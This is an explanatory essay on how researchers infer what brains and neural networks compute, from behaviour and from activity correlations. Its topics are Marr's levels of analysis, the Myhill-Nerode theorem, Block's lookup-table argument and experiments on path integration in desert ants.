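# Inferring internal computation from behaviour and from activity correlations, in animals and in neural networks

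## Two ways of finding out what a system computes

People who study brains and people who study artificial neural networks both want to know what a system computes, but most of what they can easily observe is what it does. Two methods are common. In the first, researchers infer what the system must compute from its behaviour, which here means everything an observer can record from outside (which outputs follow which histories of inputs, including the errors and the timing). In the second, they look inside the system for activity that varies with something in the world, such as a place, a sound or a choice. Both methods come from the study of animals and people, and researchers now apply them to language models, the networks that produce text in chatbots.

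A desert ant leaves its nest, wanders in loops until it finds food, and then runs home in a nearly straight line, an ability biologists call path integration. One researcher asks what any animal that does this has to keep track of. Presumably that is the distance and direction of the nest, or something from which the ant can work them out. Another researcher records from ants' brains and looks for neurons whose firing varies with distance from home. If both succeed, the first researcher knows something that the ant's brain must do, but not where or how the brain does it. The second has found a set of neurons but doesn't yet have evidence that the ant uses them to get home.

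### Computation, algorithm and mechanism

Asking how an ant finds its way home can mean asking about the computation, the algorithm or the mechanism. The computation, or the function that a system computes, is the mapping from inputs to outputs, regardless of the steps between them. For the ant, the input is the whole outward walk and the output is a heading and a distance to run. The algorithm is the series of steps and internal quantities that carries out the mapping. An ant could keep running totals of its distance north and east of the nest and update both at every step. It could also store each leg of the walk and add the legs together only once it has found food. Both algorithms give the same route home, but the second needs more memory after a long search. The mechanism is the physical parts that carry out the algorithm, which in an ant are neurons and their connections.

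The vision scientist David Marr made this division standard under the name "levels of analysis", and called the mechanism "implementation". In the chapter *In Defense of the Approach* of his book on vision, Marr (1982) held that the task alone determines the computation, while the algorithm also depends on the hardware. Brains may suit steps that run in parallel, whereas the digital computers of his day suited serial ones. His collaborator Poggio later recalled that they had begun with circuits, algorithms and behaviour, and that Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. The change matters because behaviour is a record of what the animal did, whereas a claim about the computation also covers what it would do on walks that nobody has watched.

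*Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, 2017) uses sound localization as one of its main examples, a case in which researchers have worked out the computation, the algorithm and the circuit. A barn owl can tell in the dark whether a sound comes from the left or the right, partly from the tiny difference between the sound's arrival times at the two ears. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed an algorithm for this, in which neurons receive signals from both ears over paths with different delays and fire most when the two signals coincide. If a sound reaches the left ear 100 microseconds before the right, the most active neuron is the one whose path from the left ear is 100 microseconds slower than its path from the right. The position of the most active neuron therefore gives the direction of the sound. Later experiments on barn owls largely confirmed the scheme, including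 the delay lines. Mammals such as gerbils were then found to solve the same problem with a different algorithm and a different circuit, so knowing that an animal turns sounds into directions isn't enough to tell which method it uses.

### The form of each inference

Put as bare logic, the behavioural researcher's reasoning runs:

> Behaviour B is impossible without internal state S. The animal shows B. So the animal has S.

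This necessity argument is valid in form, and the only difficulty is supporting its first premise, that B is impossible without S. Watching the animal establishes only that B occurs. The premise covers every system that could ever show B, including designs nobody has thought of, so supporting it takes a proof or at least a careful argument.

Part of that argument is easy to make for the ant. Imagine two ants on identical bare sand under the same sun, one south of its nest and the other east of its nest, and each sets off toward its nest. If their surroundings are the same, the ants must differ internally, and only their past walks can have caused the difference. They differ in their internal state, which is whatever inside a system carries the effect of past inputs forward to later outputs. This inference depends on the surroundings being the same, because an ant that could follow a scent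 trail or see its nest would need no record of its walk. It also shows only that the two ants differ internally, and leaves open whether either of them holds anything like a pair of coordinates.

The researcher with the electrodes reasons differently:

> Activity A varies with X. So A represents X.

The conclusion does not follow here, because a recording of A and X cannot show that the rest of the system uses A as information about X. A correlation is a tendency of two quantities to vary together, as when a neuron fires 10 times a second at 5 metres from the nest and 20 times a second at 10 metres. But on an ant's way out, its distance from home tends to rise along with the time since it left, the number of steps it has taken and perhaps its body temperature, so a neuron that responds to heat could look like one that responds to distance. Good experimental design can separate these quantities,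 but even a neuron that follows only distance might have no effect on the steering. Calling such activity a neural correlate does not imply that it causes anything.

Decoding is a more powerful way to find correlates. The researcher trains a classifier or a regression to predict a stimulus, thought or choice from recorded activity; with the ants, she might fit a formula that turns the firing of fifty neurons into a distance, using half of the walks, and test it on the other half. If the formula predicts well, information about distance is there in the recordings for anyone who has the formula. Whether the ant's brain has anything that does the formula's job is a separate matter. (A classifier can also only choose among the categories that its trainers gave it, which limits what decoding can find out about thoughts.)

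The best-known dispute over this step concerns mirror neurons, cells in a monkey's premotor cortex that fire both when the monkey performs an action with a certain goal and when it sees another individual do so. Many researchers reasoned that if an intention can be decoded from the same cells in both situations, then the watching monkey has understood the other's intention. Krakauer and colleagues objected that these studies did not independently test whether the monkey understood anything, so its understanding was an interpretation of the firing rather than a result. Their objection seems right, and it also applies to much decoding work outside the mirror-neuron literature.

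To get closer to the missing premise, researchers intervene by changing, silencing or replacing internal activity to see whether the output changes as predicted. If certain neurons hold the ant's distance from home, then holding their activity at the level for 5 metres should make an ant that is 10 metres out stop about halfway home. The specific change matters because if silencing the neurons merely makes the ant stagger, the experiment shows that they matter for running but not whether they hold distance.

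Krakauer and colleagues think neuroscientists expect too much even of successful interventions. Suppose silencing a circuit abolishes a behaviour and activating it produces the behaviour, which shows that the circuit is both necessary and sufficient. Papers then tend to add that the circuit "underlies", "mediates" or "is involved in" the behaviour, but these filler verbs, as the article calls them, only restate the causal finding. Someone could know that this mechanism matters and still lack the algorithm, the rules that would let a robot do the same thing.

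### Access to a brain and access to a network

An artificial neural network consists of units that pass numbers to one another. Suppose a small network is trained to guide a simulated ant home, taking in the ant's walk step by step and then outputting a heading for the nest. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next, and they stay fixed once training ends. If a weight is −2, a rise of 1 in the sending unit lowers the receiving unit's input by 2. Its activations are the numbers the units take on while the network processes a particular input, so they may differ between a walk that ends east of the nest and one that ends north of it.

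A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a chosen property from activations, such as whether the nest lies north or south at the end of the walk. Probing is a form of decoding and has the same weakness. Activation patching is an intervention in which the researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies chosen activations from one run into the other. Suppose one walk ends north of the nest, so the way home is south, and another ends east of it. If the network uses the copied activations as its record of position, pasting them from the eastern walk into the northern one should make the simulated ant head west. A patch that has this effect provides much of the evidence that a probe does not, but only for the walks and activations the researcher tried, and it does not show how the network built the record.

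An investigator of a brain has nothing like this control. She usually records from a small share of the neurons, seldom knows how strong their connections are, and cannot return the brain to exactly the same state to repeat a moment with one thing changed. An investigator who has a network's weights can read every activation, repeat the same run, and change one number while leaving everything else as it was. Mechanistic interpretability uses this access to try to explain a network's outputs by the algorithm that its weights and activations carry out. Outsiders who can only send questions to a company's model lack this access and have to study its behaviour. In *EP 339 John Krakauer on Why Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer told the podcast host Jim Rutt that such networks are a new kind of creature for psychologists and neuroscientists to study.

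But access to a system's internals does not by itself explain what the system computes. Biologists know the genome of the roundworm *C. elegans*, its cell types and every connection between its neurons, yet Krakauer and colleagues still call the understanding of how these produce the worm's behaviour "frustratingly incomplete". The comparison with neural networks is slightly inexact, since a wiring diagram leaves out much that a full set of weights includes, but it gives some reason to doubt that the weights alone will explain what a network computes.

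### Whether behaviour should come first

Krakauer and colleagues therefore recommend first breaking the behaviour into component processes, then proposing algorithms for them, and in most cases looking for the neurons only after that. One of their reasons is that different circuits can produce the same behaviour and the same circuit can serve different behaviours, so a catalogue of neural activity is not enough on its own to identify the functions.

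Their example from Parkinson's disease shows what the order can buy. Patients lose cells that produce dopamine, and they move slowly; medication that raises dopamine partly restores their speed. That is a solid causal fact, and it does not explain why less dopamine should make anyone slow. One might suppose that patients slow down because fast movements would miss the target. Mazzoni, Hristova and Krakauer tested patients' reaching movements in 2007 and concluded instead that patients had lost some of the implicit motivation to spend effort on speed. Experimenters then designed similar tasks for mice, found cells in a deep brain region, the dorsal striatum, whose activity varied with the vigour of movement, and reduced that vigour by suppressing the cells. The mouse experiment contains both a correlation and an intervention, but it was the human behavioural work that gave the researchers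 a reason to look for vigour at all. (Krakauer is of course citing his own study here.)

Niv (2021), in *The primacy of behavioral research for understanding the brain*, argues that behaviour is often more useful than neural measurement for finding out *what* the brain does. Even for finding out *how* the brain does it, she argues, a well-designed behavioural experiment can constrain models more tightly than many difficult and expensive neural studies. She criticises funding bodies and some journals for treating behavioural data as second-rate.

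A study of hearing by Hofman and colleagues supports a necessity argument about an internal state using behaviour alone, without recordings from neurons. *But What Behavior?* (Froemke, 2026) describes how four adults in the study wore moulds in their ears for six weeks. The moulds changed how the outer ear filters sound, and at first the wearers became very poor at judging how high up a sound came from. They recovered over several weeks, and when the moulds came out, they could locate sounds normally straight away. If the new mapping from sound to height had overwritten the old one, they should have needed time to relearn the original, so the brain must have kept both.

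Froemke is less sure that the recommendation works in general. The success stories in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* all had a computational theory that made measurable predictions, but most behaviours have no such theory. He suggests that a theory of those behaviours may become possible only after researchers push animals to their limits under quite artificial conditions.

The neuroscientist György Buzsáki would reverse the order and begin with the brain. He objects that neuroscience took words such as "imagination" and "volition" from philosophy and psychology, with little guarantee that each one corresponds to a distinct mechanism. Poeppel and Adolfi (2020), in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, reply by comparing the questions "What is a mechanism for X?" and "What is Y a mechanism for?" Someone who asks how an owl locates sounds knows roughly what to look for. Someone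 who starts from the brain would have to notice that certain axons differ systematically in length and then guess what the arrangement is for, and it is hard to see why anyone would measure those lengths without already suspecting an answer. Poeppel also co-wrote the 2017 article, so he is defending a position he had already argued for. Buzsáki's worry still seems fair for a word like "volition", but much less so for a task like locating a sound, where an experimenter can measure both the input and the output.

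A more basic limit is that behaviour does not determine the mechanism, and often does not determine the algorithm either. *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (Anderson, 1978) addresses a dispute about whether people store mental images in a picture-like form or as propositions, meaning abstract statements that are true or false. Anderson argued that no claim about a representation can be tested without also specifying the processes that work on it, and that wide classes of different representations can then yield identical predictions about behaviour. Suppose, for example, that pictures and propositions translate into each other without loss. Let *T* be the process that turns one picture into the next, and let *f* translate pictures into propositions. A rival theory can then hold that the mind stores only propositions and works on them with *f* ∘ *T* ∘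 *f*⁻¹, which translates a proposition into a picture, applies *T*, and translates the result back into a proposition. Each state in one theory corresponds to a state in the other, and if corresponding states lead to the same responses after the same delays, no behavioural experiment can distinguish the theories.

Anderson allowed that parsimony and efficiency might narrow the choice, but concluded that "barring decisive physiological data" it would stay open. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, answered that the theorem did not support so strong a conclusion, partly by questioning the assumption that an invertible translation exists. If pictures hold details that the propositions drop, two different pictures can become the same list of statements. Then *f*⁻¹ does not exist, and the imitation can fail in ways that an experiment might detect. So the indeterminacy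 depends on which theories one compares. In the conversation with Rutt, Krakauer also left a role for neural data, which he said can decide between candidate algorithms once behavioural work has narrowed the field to a few.

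## A sealed machine known only by its inputs and outputs

The kind of proof a necessity argument needs is easiest to find for machines much simpler than an ant. Suppose an investigator has a box with two buttons, marked 0 and 1, and a light on top. She can press the buttons in any order and watch the light, but she can't open the box.

Suppose also that the box contains a finite-state machine, a device that is always in one of a fixed, finite number of states. A full description of the machine lists its states, the state it starts in, a rule that gives the next state for each combination of present state and input, and a rule that gives the output for each state. A turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it and a push locks it again. The machine has no memory apart from its state, so if two different pasts lead to the same state, the difference between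 them doesn't affect what happens afterwards.

### Telling states apart from outside

In 1957 John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved a theorem that turns this property into a test. If two input histories, *x* and *y*, give different outputs when followed by the same continuation *z*, they must have left the machine in different states. From the same state, the inputs in *z* would have taken the machine through the same series of states to the same output. The reasoning is much the same as for the two ants on identical sand, with the continuation in place of the run home.

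Two histories are equivalent if no continuation of any length separates them. All possible histories can therefore be grouped into classes of equivalent histories. According to the theorem, the number of classes equals the number of states in the smallest machine with that behaviour. If there are infinitely many classes, no finite-state machine can produce the behaviour.

Suppose that the light is on exactly when the number of 1s so far is divisible by three. It is on at the start, since zero is divisible by three, and pressing 0 never changes it. The investigator compares three short histories:

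| History | Light now | Light after one more 1 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | on | off |
| 1 | off | off |
| 11 | off | on |

The light is on after the empty history and off after the histories 1 and 11. One more 1 turns the light on after 11 but leaves it off after 1. Each of the three histories must therefore leave the box in a different state, so the box has at least three states, however it is built. Three states are enough, because if two histories have the same remainder when their number of 1s is divided by three, the light will respond in the same way to any further inputs.

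If the machine has three states, their order also follows from its behaviour. Let A, B and C be the states for remainders 0, 1 and 2. Pressing 1 in A must lead to B, because the history 1 leads there, and pressing 1 in B must lead to C. A third 1 gives the history 111. No continuation separates this from the empty history, so the machine must be back in A. Pressing 0 leaves the state unchanged. Any other three-state machine with this behaviour has the same transitions, with different names for the states.

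Some behaviours need more memory than any finite machine has. One example is a box that lights up whenever it has received equally many 0s and 1s. Five 0s turn the light on after five 1s but not after six. The same is true of any two different numbers of 1s, so the box needs a separate state for each number. In *Formalising the role of behaviour in neuroscience* (2024), Piantadosi and Gallistel apply a related kind of proof to an ant that can tell how far it is from its nest. Other researchers have based tests of neural networks on the Myhill-Nerode theorem.

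### Six states that behave like three

Suppose the box actually contains a ring of six states, numbered 0 to 5. Each 1 moves it on by one state, and the light is on in states 0 and 3. Perhaps an earlier model also had a buzzer that sounded at every sixth 1, and the manufacturer removed the buzzer but left the rest of the mechanism unchanged. However long the investigator presses buttons, this box will behave exactly like the ring of three. No further sequence of inputs can distinguish state 0 from state 3, because the light is on in both and takes three more 1s to come on again.

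The machine need not be a ring. It might track the remainder and also record the last button pressed, but never use that record. In any machine that behaves this way, merging the states that give the same outputs for every further sequence of button presses leaves the ring of three. In the ring of six, this means merging 0 with 3, 1 with 4 and 2 with 5. The theorem therefore gives a minimum number of states and a pattern that any such machine must contain, but it does not identify the machine in the box.

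It gives even less information about the parts. A wheel with three notches could keep track of the remainder, and so could two switches whose positions off-off, off-on and on-on stand for remainders 0, 1 and 2. Someone who opened the two-switch box would find no switch that is on only when the remainder is 1, because the box stores the remainder in the positions of both switches together.

### What a finite experiment leaves open

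So far we have assumed that the investigator knows how the light behaves after every possible history, but nobody can learn this by pressing buttons. In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, there is another machine that would have given the same results but that some further experiment would distinguish from the first. This holds even if she has several copies of the box, all starting in the same state.

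If her longest run was 1,000 presses, one such machine is a box that keeps the remainder and also counts presses, and whose light stays on permanently after press 1,000. About 3,000 states are enough. Her experiment would have given the same results with that box, although a slightly longer run would have shown the difference. By contrast, no run of any length distinguishes the ring of six from the ring of three.

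A known limit on the number of states removes Moore's difficulty. Suppose the manufacturer guarantees that the box has at most six states, and the investigator wants to know whether it behaves exactly like the three-state ring. The two machines then have at most nine states between them. These can be sorted into two groups, according to whether the light is on or off. The first round of splitting divides any group whose members differ after one press, the second divides any whose members differ after two, and so on. Once a round produces no new group, no later round will either. Since the sorting starts with two groups and can't end with more than nine, at most seven rounds can produce new groups, so any difference between the machines must show up within seven presses. There are 2⁷ = 128 sequences of seven presses. If the light follows the rule throughout all of them, with the box reset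 each time, it will follow the rule forever, though the investigator still won't know whether the box has three states or six.

For animals, a limit of this kind exists but is too large to be useful. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and if each could only be on or off, the worm could still be in 2³⁰² states, or about 8 × 10⁹⁰. Even small machines can take too long to test. A combination lock that opens after the right series of 40 binary digits needs only 41 states, yet someone trying codes at random may go through about a trillion before it opens. In practice, then, a claim about what an animal or a network would do on untried inputs rests partly on the assumption that the rule seen so far continues to hold, which is often reasonable but which the experiment has not proved.

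### Block's lookup table

Even complete knowledge of a system's behaviour might not show that it works anything out. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds an hour's sensible conversation without thinking. A large team of programmers first lists every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies make sense. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and prints its second sentence. After the interrogator's next sentence, it searches for conversations that begin with all three, and so on. Block argued that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" even though it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone says, and that intelligence therefore can't simply be the capacity to do so.

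The same trick works for the box with the light. Its maker could list every sequence of up to 300 presses and write "on" or "off" beside each. A box that looked up its answers in this list would have no part that counts in threes, because the maker would have done the counting beforehand. Block similarly credits his machine's intelligence to its programmers.

Still, the table is consistent with the theorem. This is easiest to see if the table is a branching tree, a form Block also considered. Each press takes the box down one branch, and the box has to keep track of its place in the tree. That place is its state, which differs after 1 and after 11, as the theorem requires. The table has far more states than it needs, but it does make the three distinctions. It is a counterexample to the further inference from "the box keeps these histories apart" to "the box counts in threes", which is a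 claim about the algorithm.

The usual reply is that the table would be too big. There are 2³⁰⁰ sequences of 300 presses, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, while common estimates put the number of atoms in the observable universe at around 10⁸⁰. A desk-sized box that works for all of these sequences must therefore reach the same state after many different histories. If it never makes a mistake, it can only merge histories that require the same outputs from then on, meaning those with the same remainder, at least while enough presses are left to expose an error.

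The investigator can use this without trying every sequence. Suppose the box holds a partial table of 10²⁰ sequences of 300 presses and guesses whenever a sequence is missing. A sequence she chooses at random will almost certainly be missing. The light should be off for about two thirds of all sequences, so always guessing "off" is right about two times in three. The chance of getting 100 random sequences right this way is (2/3)¹⁰⁰, or roughly 2 in 10¹⁸. If the box gets all 100 right, it almost certainly isn't relying on a table with a fixed guess for the gaps.

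Block had considered the size of his own machine. He assumed 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and 100 sentences in an hour, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence, and a single conceivable exception refutes such a claim. This seems right, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what is inside an actual box or an actual ant, because a table that can't physically exist can't be inside either one.

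Block also suggested ways of making the machine smaller. It could converse in Basic English, which has 850 words, or aim only for the level of ordinary people, who get bored and misread things. A hybrid could combine a few conversation trees with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. Block conceded that such savings only postpone the combinatorial explosion. The hybrid is probably still the main concern in practice, because a system that has memorised the common cases and handles the rest crudely can pass any test made up of common cases. Testing long and unusual inputs can expose such a system.

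The artificial intelligence researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search. One might therefore amend the definition to count only systems that reply sensibly without such an explosion. Block answered that anyone who does this has accepted his point, because the amended definition places a condition on what happens inside the system. Anyone who argues from the table's size makes a similar concession, because behaviour alone does not rule out the table. The investigator also needs to know roughly how much the box can store.

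The size argument also doesn't exclude every strange design. Block imagined a computer that calculates the movements of all the particles in a person's body to work out what that person would type. It needs no more equipment for a year of conversation than for an hour. He thought this machine wouldn't be intelligent either, which is more debatable. Whether it is intelligent matters little for a necessity argument, since an accurate simulation would have to distinguish all the histories that affect the person's later replies.

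### Different codes for the same states

Ruling out the giant table still leaves all the machines that go through the same steps with their states coded differently. Anderson raised this difficulty about pictures and propositions. He divided any theory of mental representation into an encoding process that turns a stimulus into an internal representation, processes that turn one representation into another, and a decoding process that turns the result into a response. His guarantee that one theory can imitate another requires what he called the preservation of internal distinctions. If the original theory represents two stimuli differently, the imitation must do so too. A rival account of the box may therefore recode the states but may not merge them. Anderson's argument is thus compatible with the conclusion of the Myhill-Nerode theorem, and concerns only the form in which a system holds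 the distinctions.

Reaction times and errors can help distinguish boxes that normally give the same answers. One box might store only the remainder, while another records every press on a tape and recounts all the 1s after each press. The tape box takes longer to answer after 200 presses than after two. If the first box misses a 1, its light will come on one press of 1 too late from then on, but if the tape box misreads its tape during one recount, at most that one answer will be wrong.

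This evidence strengthens the necessity argument, because the delay can count as part of the output. Two presses and 200 presses may give the same remainder, but if the box responds more slowly after 200, the two histories must have left it in different states. The box that stores only the remainder could match the tape box's delays only if it also kept a record of the number of presses. Errors can reveal further differences between states in the same way, although when errors are random, we have to compare the probabilities of outputs rather than single outputs. Neither delays nor errors show what form the record takes.

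Anderson argued that a rival theory could match reaction times too. His example was a task in which people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. On one theory, the mind holds the letter as a grid of filled and empty cells, turns the grid upright in small steps, and compares it with a stored letter. On the rival theory, the mind holds a list of propositions about the letter's lines, including their angles to its axis, and changes those angles in equally small steps. A letter with twice the tilt needs twice as many steps in either theory, so both predict the same increase in time.

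The imitation works only if the rival is fast enough. In the general proof, the rival has to perform both translations and the original step in the time that the original takes for the step alone. Anderson assumed that it could. He accepted that knowledge of the brain might one day rule this out, but thought that nobody had such knowledge in 1978. Reaction times can therefore exclude a rival only if we have independent evidence about how long its operations take.

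Resource limits can make a rival theory implausible without ruling it out. Anderson discussed results from Lynn Cooper suggesting that people match complex pictures as fast as simple ones, but that complexity slows them down when the material is verbal. A theory with a single code for both could reproduce this, but only by supposing that the mind holds back some of its processing power whenever the material is verbal, which Anderson called "outrageously inefficient". Similarly, he noted that the designers of the programming language INTERLISP had added arrays and character strings to its original lists because lists could do the same jobs only very slowly. This inclined him towards three separate codes in the mind, for spatial, verbal and abstract information, though he also saw the simplicity of a single code as a reason to prefer it. He hoped that such considerations might settle how many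 codes there are, but was pessimistic about finding out what any of them is like.

Hayes-Roth rejected the idea that a propositional theory deserves equal credit merely because it *can* account for data that support images. He held that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively, particularly for images that work in an analogue way. Anderson had anticipated part of this complaint, that one theory predicts a result while the other only adjusts to it afterwards. He replied that the prediction came from a representation together with a process, so it supports the pair and not the representation alone. He was right, but there is still good reason to prefer a pair that predicts new reaction times and errors in advance over rivals that have to be repaired after each experiment, even if a perfect imitation of that pair exists in principle.

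Anderson thought researchers should worry less about finding the one true model and more about building one that fits the existing results, which no model of imagery did at the time. Evidence against a model also counts against all its equivalents, however many there are. If the light stays off after the sixth 1, the ring of three, the ring of six and every recoded version of either are all wrong.

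## Desert ants that run straight home

The ant *Cataglyphis fortis* lives in the salt pans and dunes of North Africa, where the ground is often flat and bare for hundreds of metres. It searches for food along a winding path, then runs straight home. These trips can be as long as 1,200 metres, according to *Path integration in a three-dimensional world*, and some last more than an hour.

Researchers can test whether the ant sees or smells the nest by moving the ant. If they pick it up at a food source and put it down 20 metres to the east on similar ground, it still runs in the direction that would have taken it home from the food, and for about the right distance. It ends up about 20 metres east of the nest and starts to search there, where the nest should have been.

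Another species, the balbyter ant, makes the same mistake even close to home. In *The balbyter ant Camponotus fulvopilosus combines several navigational strategies to support homing*, experimenters moved 24 ants half a metre sideways from a feeder 125 centimetres from the nest. The ants first ran in the direction that would have led from the feeder to the nest, for an average of 48 centimetres in one group and 65 in the other, before curving towards the nest. The first stretch of the run therefore depends on the ant's earlier walk and not on anything it can sense of the nest, as the argument about two ants on identical sand requires.

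### Adding up the walk

Path integration, which sailors call dead reckoning, means keeping a running sum of one's own movements. The 2025 review *Path integration and optic flow in flying insects* notes that researchers have studied it in species from arthropods to humans. The ant needs the direction and distance of each part of its walk. It gets the direction mainly from the sun's position and the polarisation of skylight.

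Let a stride have length *s* and heading *θ*, measured clockwise from north. It moves the ant *s* sin *θ* to the east and *s* cos *θ* to the north. A normal stride is about 13 millimetres long, so one that heads 30° east of north adds 6.5 millimetres to the eastward total and 11.3 to the northward total. Over a whole walk, the totals give the ant's position relative to the nest. Here is a walk with three legs:

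| Leg | Metres east of nest | Metres north of nest |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m north | 0 | 60 |
| 30 m east | 30 | 60 |
| 20 m south | 30 | 40 |

The ant has walked 110 metres, and the nest now lies 30 metres to the west and 40 to the south. That puts the nest √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres away, about 37° west of due south. Biologists call this combination of distance and direction the home vector. The totals don't record the route, so an ant that had walked 50 metres straight to the same spot would have the same home vector.

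### Ants on stilts

Researchers understood how ants find direction long before they understood how ants measure distance. In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf tested an idea from 1904 that ants measure distance by their strides. They trained ants to walk 10 metres along a narrow channel from the nest to a feeder and caught them there. They then lengthened some ants' legs with stilts made of pig bristles and superglue, and shortened other ants' legs by cutting them halfway along the shin.

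The experimenters then gave each ant some food to carry home and placed the ant in a second channel, parallel to the first but without a nest. A homing ant runs steadily until it has covered the distance to the nest, then turns round and paces back and forth. The experimenters took the median position of the first six turns as the ant's estimate of where the nest was. They tested the altered ants again after the ants had returned to the nest and walked back out to the feeder. Each group had 25 ants, and the table gives the median distances.

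| Legs on the way home | Walked out on normal legs | Walked out on the altered legs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10.20 m | |
| Stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Stumps | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

A step counter would produce this pattern. An ant that takes about 770 strides to reach the feeder should take about 770 on the way back, so it walks past the nest if its legs have been lengthened and stops short if they have been shortened. When the ant makes the outward trip on the altered legs too, its strides are the same length in both directions and the error disappears.

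The two columns also show how an experiment can reveal an internal state. Ants returning on stilts ran about 15 metres if they had walked out on normal legs, but about 10.5 metres if they had walked out on stilts. Both groups returned on stilts and started from the same place in the same channel, so the difference must come from something they retained from the outward walk.

Other ways of measuring distance don't fit the evidence. Ants on stilts were slightly slower than normal ants (0.29 metres per second rather than 0.31), so an ant that timed its run should have stopped at about 9.5 metres. Energy use is a poor candidate because ants carrying heavy loads still judge distance accurately. Honeybees rely on optic flow, the apparent movement of the ground past their eyes, but *Walking on inclines* puts its contribution in desert ants at less than 10 per cent.

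The exact size of the overshoot is harder to explain. High-speed videos of other ants showed that stilts lengthened the stride by only 14 per cent, while stumps shortened it by about a third. If the number of strides stayed the same, the ants should have run roughly 11.6 metres on stilts and 6.8 metres on stumps. The prediction for stumps is reasonably close, but the ants on stilts ran much farther than predicted. The experimenters accounted for most of the difference by assuming that these ants ran at 0.48 metres per second, because faster ants take longer strides. But they had measured only 0.29, so this correction looks weak. In a fuller analysis in 2007, they compared strides at equal stride frequency and reported that predicted and observed distances agreed. The main evidence that the ants use strides to measure distance is the direction of the errors and their disappearance in the second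 test, neither of which depends on the correction.

The name "step counter" is also slightly misleading. Stride length changes with speed, so a count alone would give the wrong distance, and *Walking on inclines* argues that the ant must also account for the length of its steps. *Two distance memories in desert ants* (2018) treats strides and optic flow as two separate odometers with their own memories. Even so, biologists learned something about the ant's algorithm from the leg experiment without touching its brain.

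### From homing to numbers

In *Formalising the role of behaviour in neuroscience*, Piantadosi and Gallistel try to prove that, under a few simple conditions, an ant that can determine its distance from the nest must have neural structures isomorphic to the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Two structures are isomorphic if one can pair off their elements so that an operation on one side always matches an operation on the other.

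One can reconstruct the argument with an ant on a straight track. The ant walks out any number of strides until it finds food, then runs the same number back. By the Myhill-Nerode test, with the run home as the continuation, walks of five and six strides must leave the ant in different internal states because they require different runs home. The same holds for any two distances, so the ant needs a separate state for each one, which we can call *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on.

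The states must also change in the right order. One more stride outward must take the ant from *s*₅ to *s*₆, and another from *s*₆ to *s*₇. If a stride took both *s*₅ and *s*₉ to *s*₆, the ant would run the same distance home from two different places, and at least one of those runs would be the wrong length. For the same reason, no number of outward strides can bring the ant back to *s*₀. So if we pair *s*₀ with 0, *s*₁ with 1 and so on, each outward stride adds one to the number paired with the ant's state.

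An ant could also reach the fifth position by walking seven strides out and two back, which might leave its brain in a slightly different state from walking five strides directly. The proof therefore has to group all states that lead to the same later behaviour, as with states 0 and 3 in the ring of six. These groups behave like numbers, even if the individual brain states don't. Piantadosi and Gallistel look for the simplest description that predicts as much of the behaviour as possible, which seems nearly equivalent.

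The article's more detailed example is path integration in two dimensions. Each group of states now corresponds to a position, such as 30 metres east and 40 metres north. If the ant then walks 3 metres east, it must enter the group for 33 metres east and 40 metres north, whatever route it took to the first position. Walking east and then north must lead to the same group as walking the same distances north and then east, because both walks end in the same place. The groups therefore combine like pairs of coordinates under addition, and the article concludes that an ant that searches for its nest in the correct place must have structures isomorphic to such coordinates.

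This is a strong result, but the phrase "neural structures" can suggest more than the argument supports. An ant that kept a list of the legs of its journey instead of running totals would also satisfy the proof, because all lists with the same total would form one group. So would an ant that stored "50 metres, 37° east of north" instead of "30 east, 40 north". The proof shows which histories the brain must distinguish and how the resulting groups must change, but not that any part of the brain holds an eastward or a northward number.

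It also assumes an idealised ant that could walk any distance. The natural numbers are infinite, but walking 1,200 metres takes about 92,000 strides. A brain that counted to 100,000 and then restarted from zero would make no mistake on any walk of that length. A real ant's behaviour is therefore evidence for only a long, finite range of numbers, and extending that range to all the natural numbers requires assuming that the same rule would hold if the ant could walk farther.

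Real ants are also imprecise. *Uncertainty about nest position influences systematic search strategies in desert ants* explains that small errors in the compass, the odometer and the summing leave an ant uncertain of the nest's position. In the leg experiment, the middle half of the normal ants' estimates spanned 2.4 metres, so one run can't show whether an ant had walked out 769 strides or 770. In principle, any difference in the average run implies a difference in state, but detecting a one-stride difference against that much scatter would take something like 300,000 ants for each distance. The evidence that ants distinguish 5 metres from 10 is therefore far stronger than the evidence that they distinguish neighbouring strides.

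The conclusion also changes if the behaviour does. Ants of the species *Veromessor pergandei* follow bending scent trails. *Route retracing* reports that they walk the separate legs of the trail home even in unfamiliar places, where they can't use familiar views to decide when to turn. Two of these ants could be at the same distance and direction from the nest but need different internal states because they had come by different routes, so a single pair of coordinates isn't enough. This doesn't refute the proof, which would require more states for these ants, but it shows that the proof's conclusion depends on describing the behaviour correctly.

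Piantadosi and Gallistel also apply their method to strings of the form *aⁿbⁿ*, in which some number of *a*'s is followed by the same number of *b*'s. Researchers often use such strings to compare animals with humans, for example by playing two kinds of sound. An animal that accepts only these strings needs a separate state for each number of *a*'s, like the box that lit up after equally many 0s and 1s. Each *a* has to move the animal one state up and each *b* one state down, like strides away from the nest and back. The same idealisations apply here. If the experimenter never uses more than four *a*'s, the animal could simply memorise the four acceptable strings.

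### Whether the ant needs a read-write memory

Gallistel (2021) earlier drew a much stronger conclusion from the same ants. *The physical basis of memory* argues that the brain must have a memory it can write to and read from, as a computer does, and that this memory probably consists of molecules inside neurons. The proof about internal states doesn't imply this, because it applies to any system with the right behaviour, whatever its parts.

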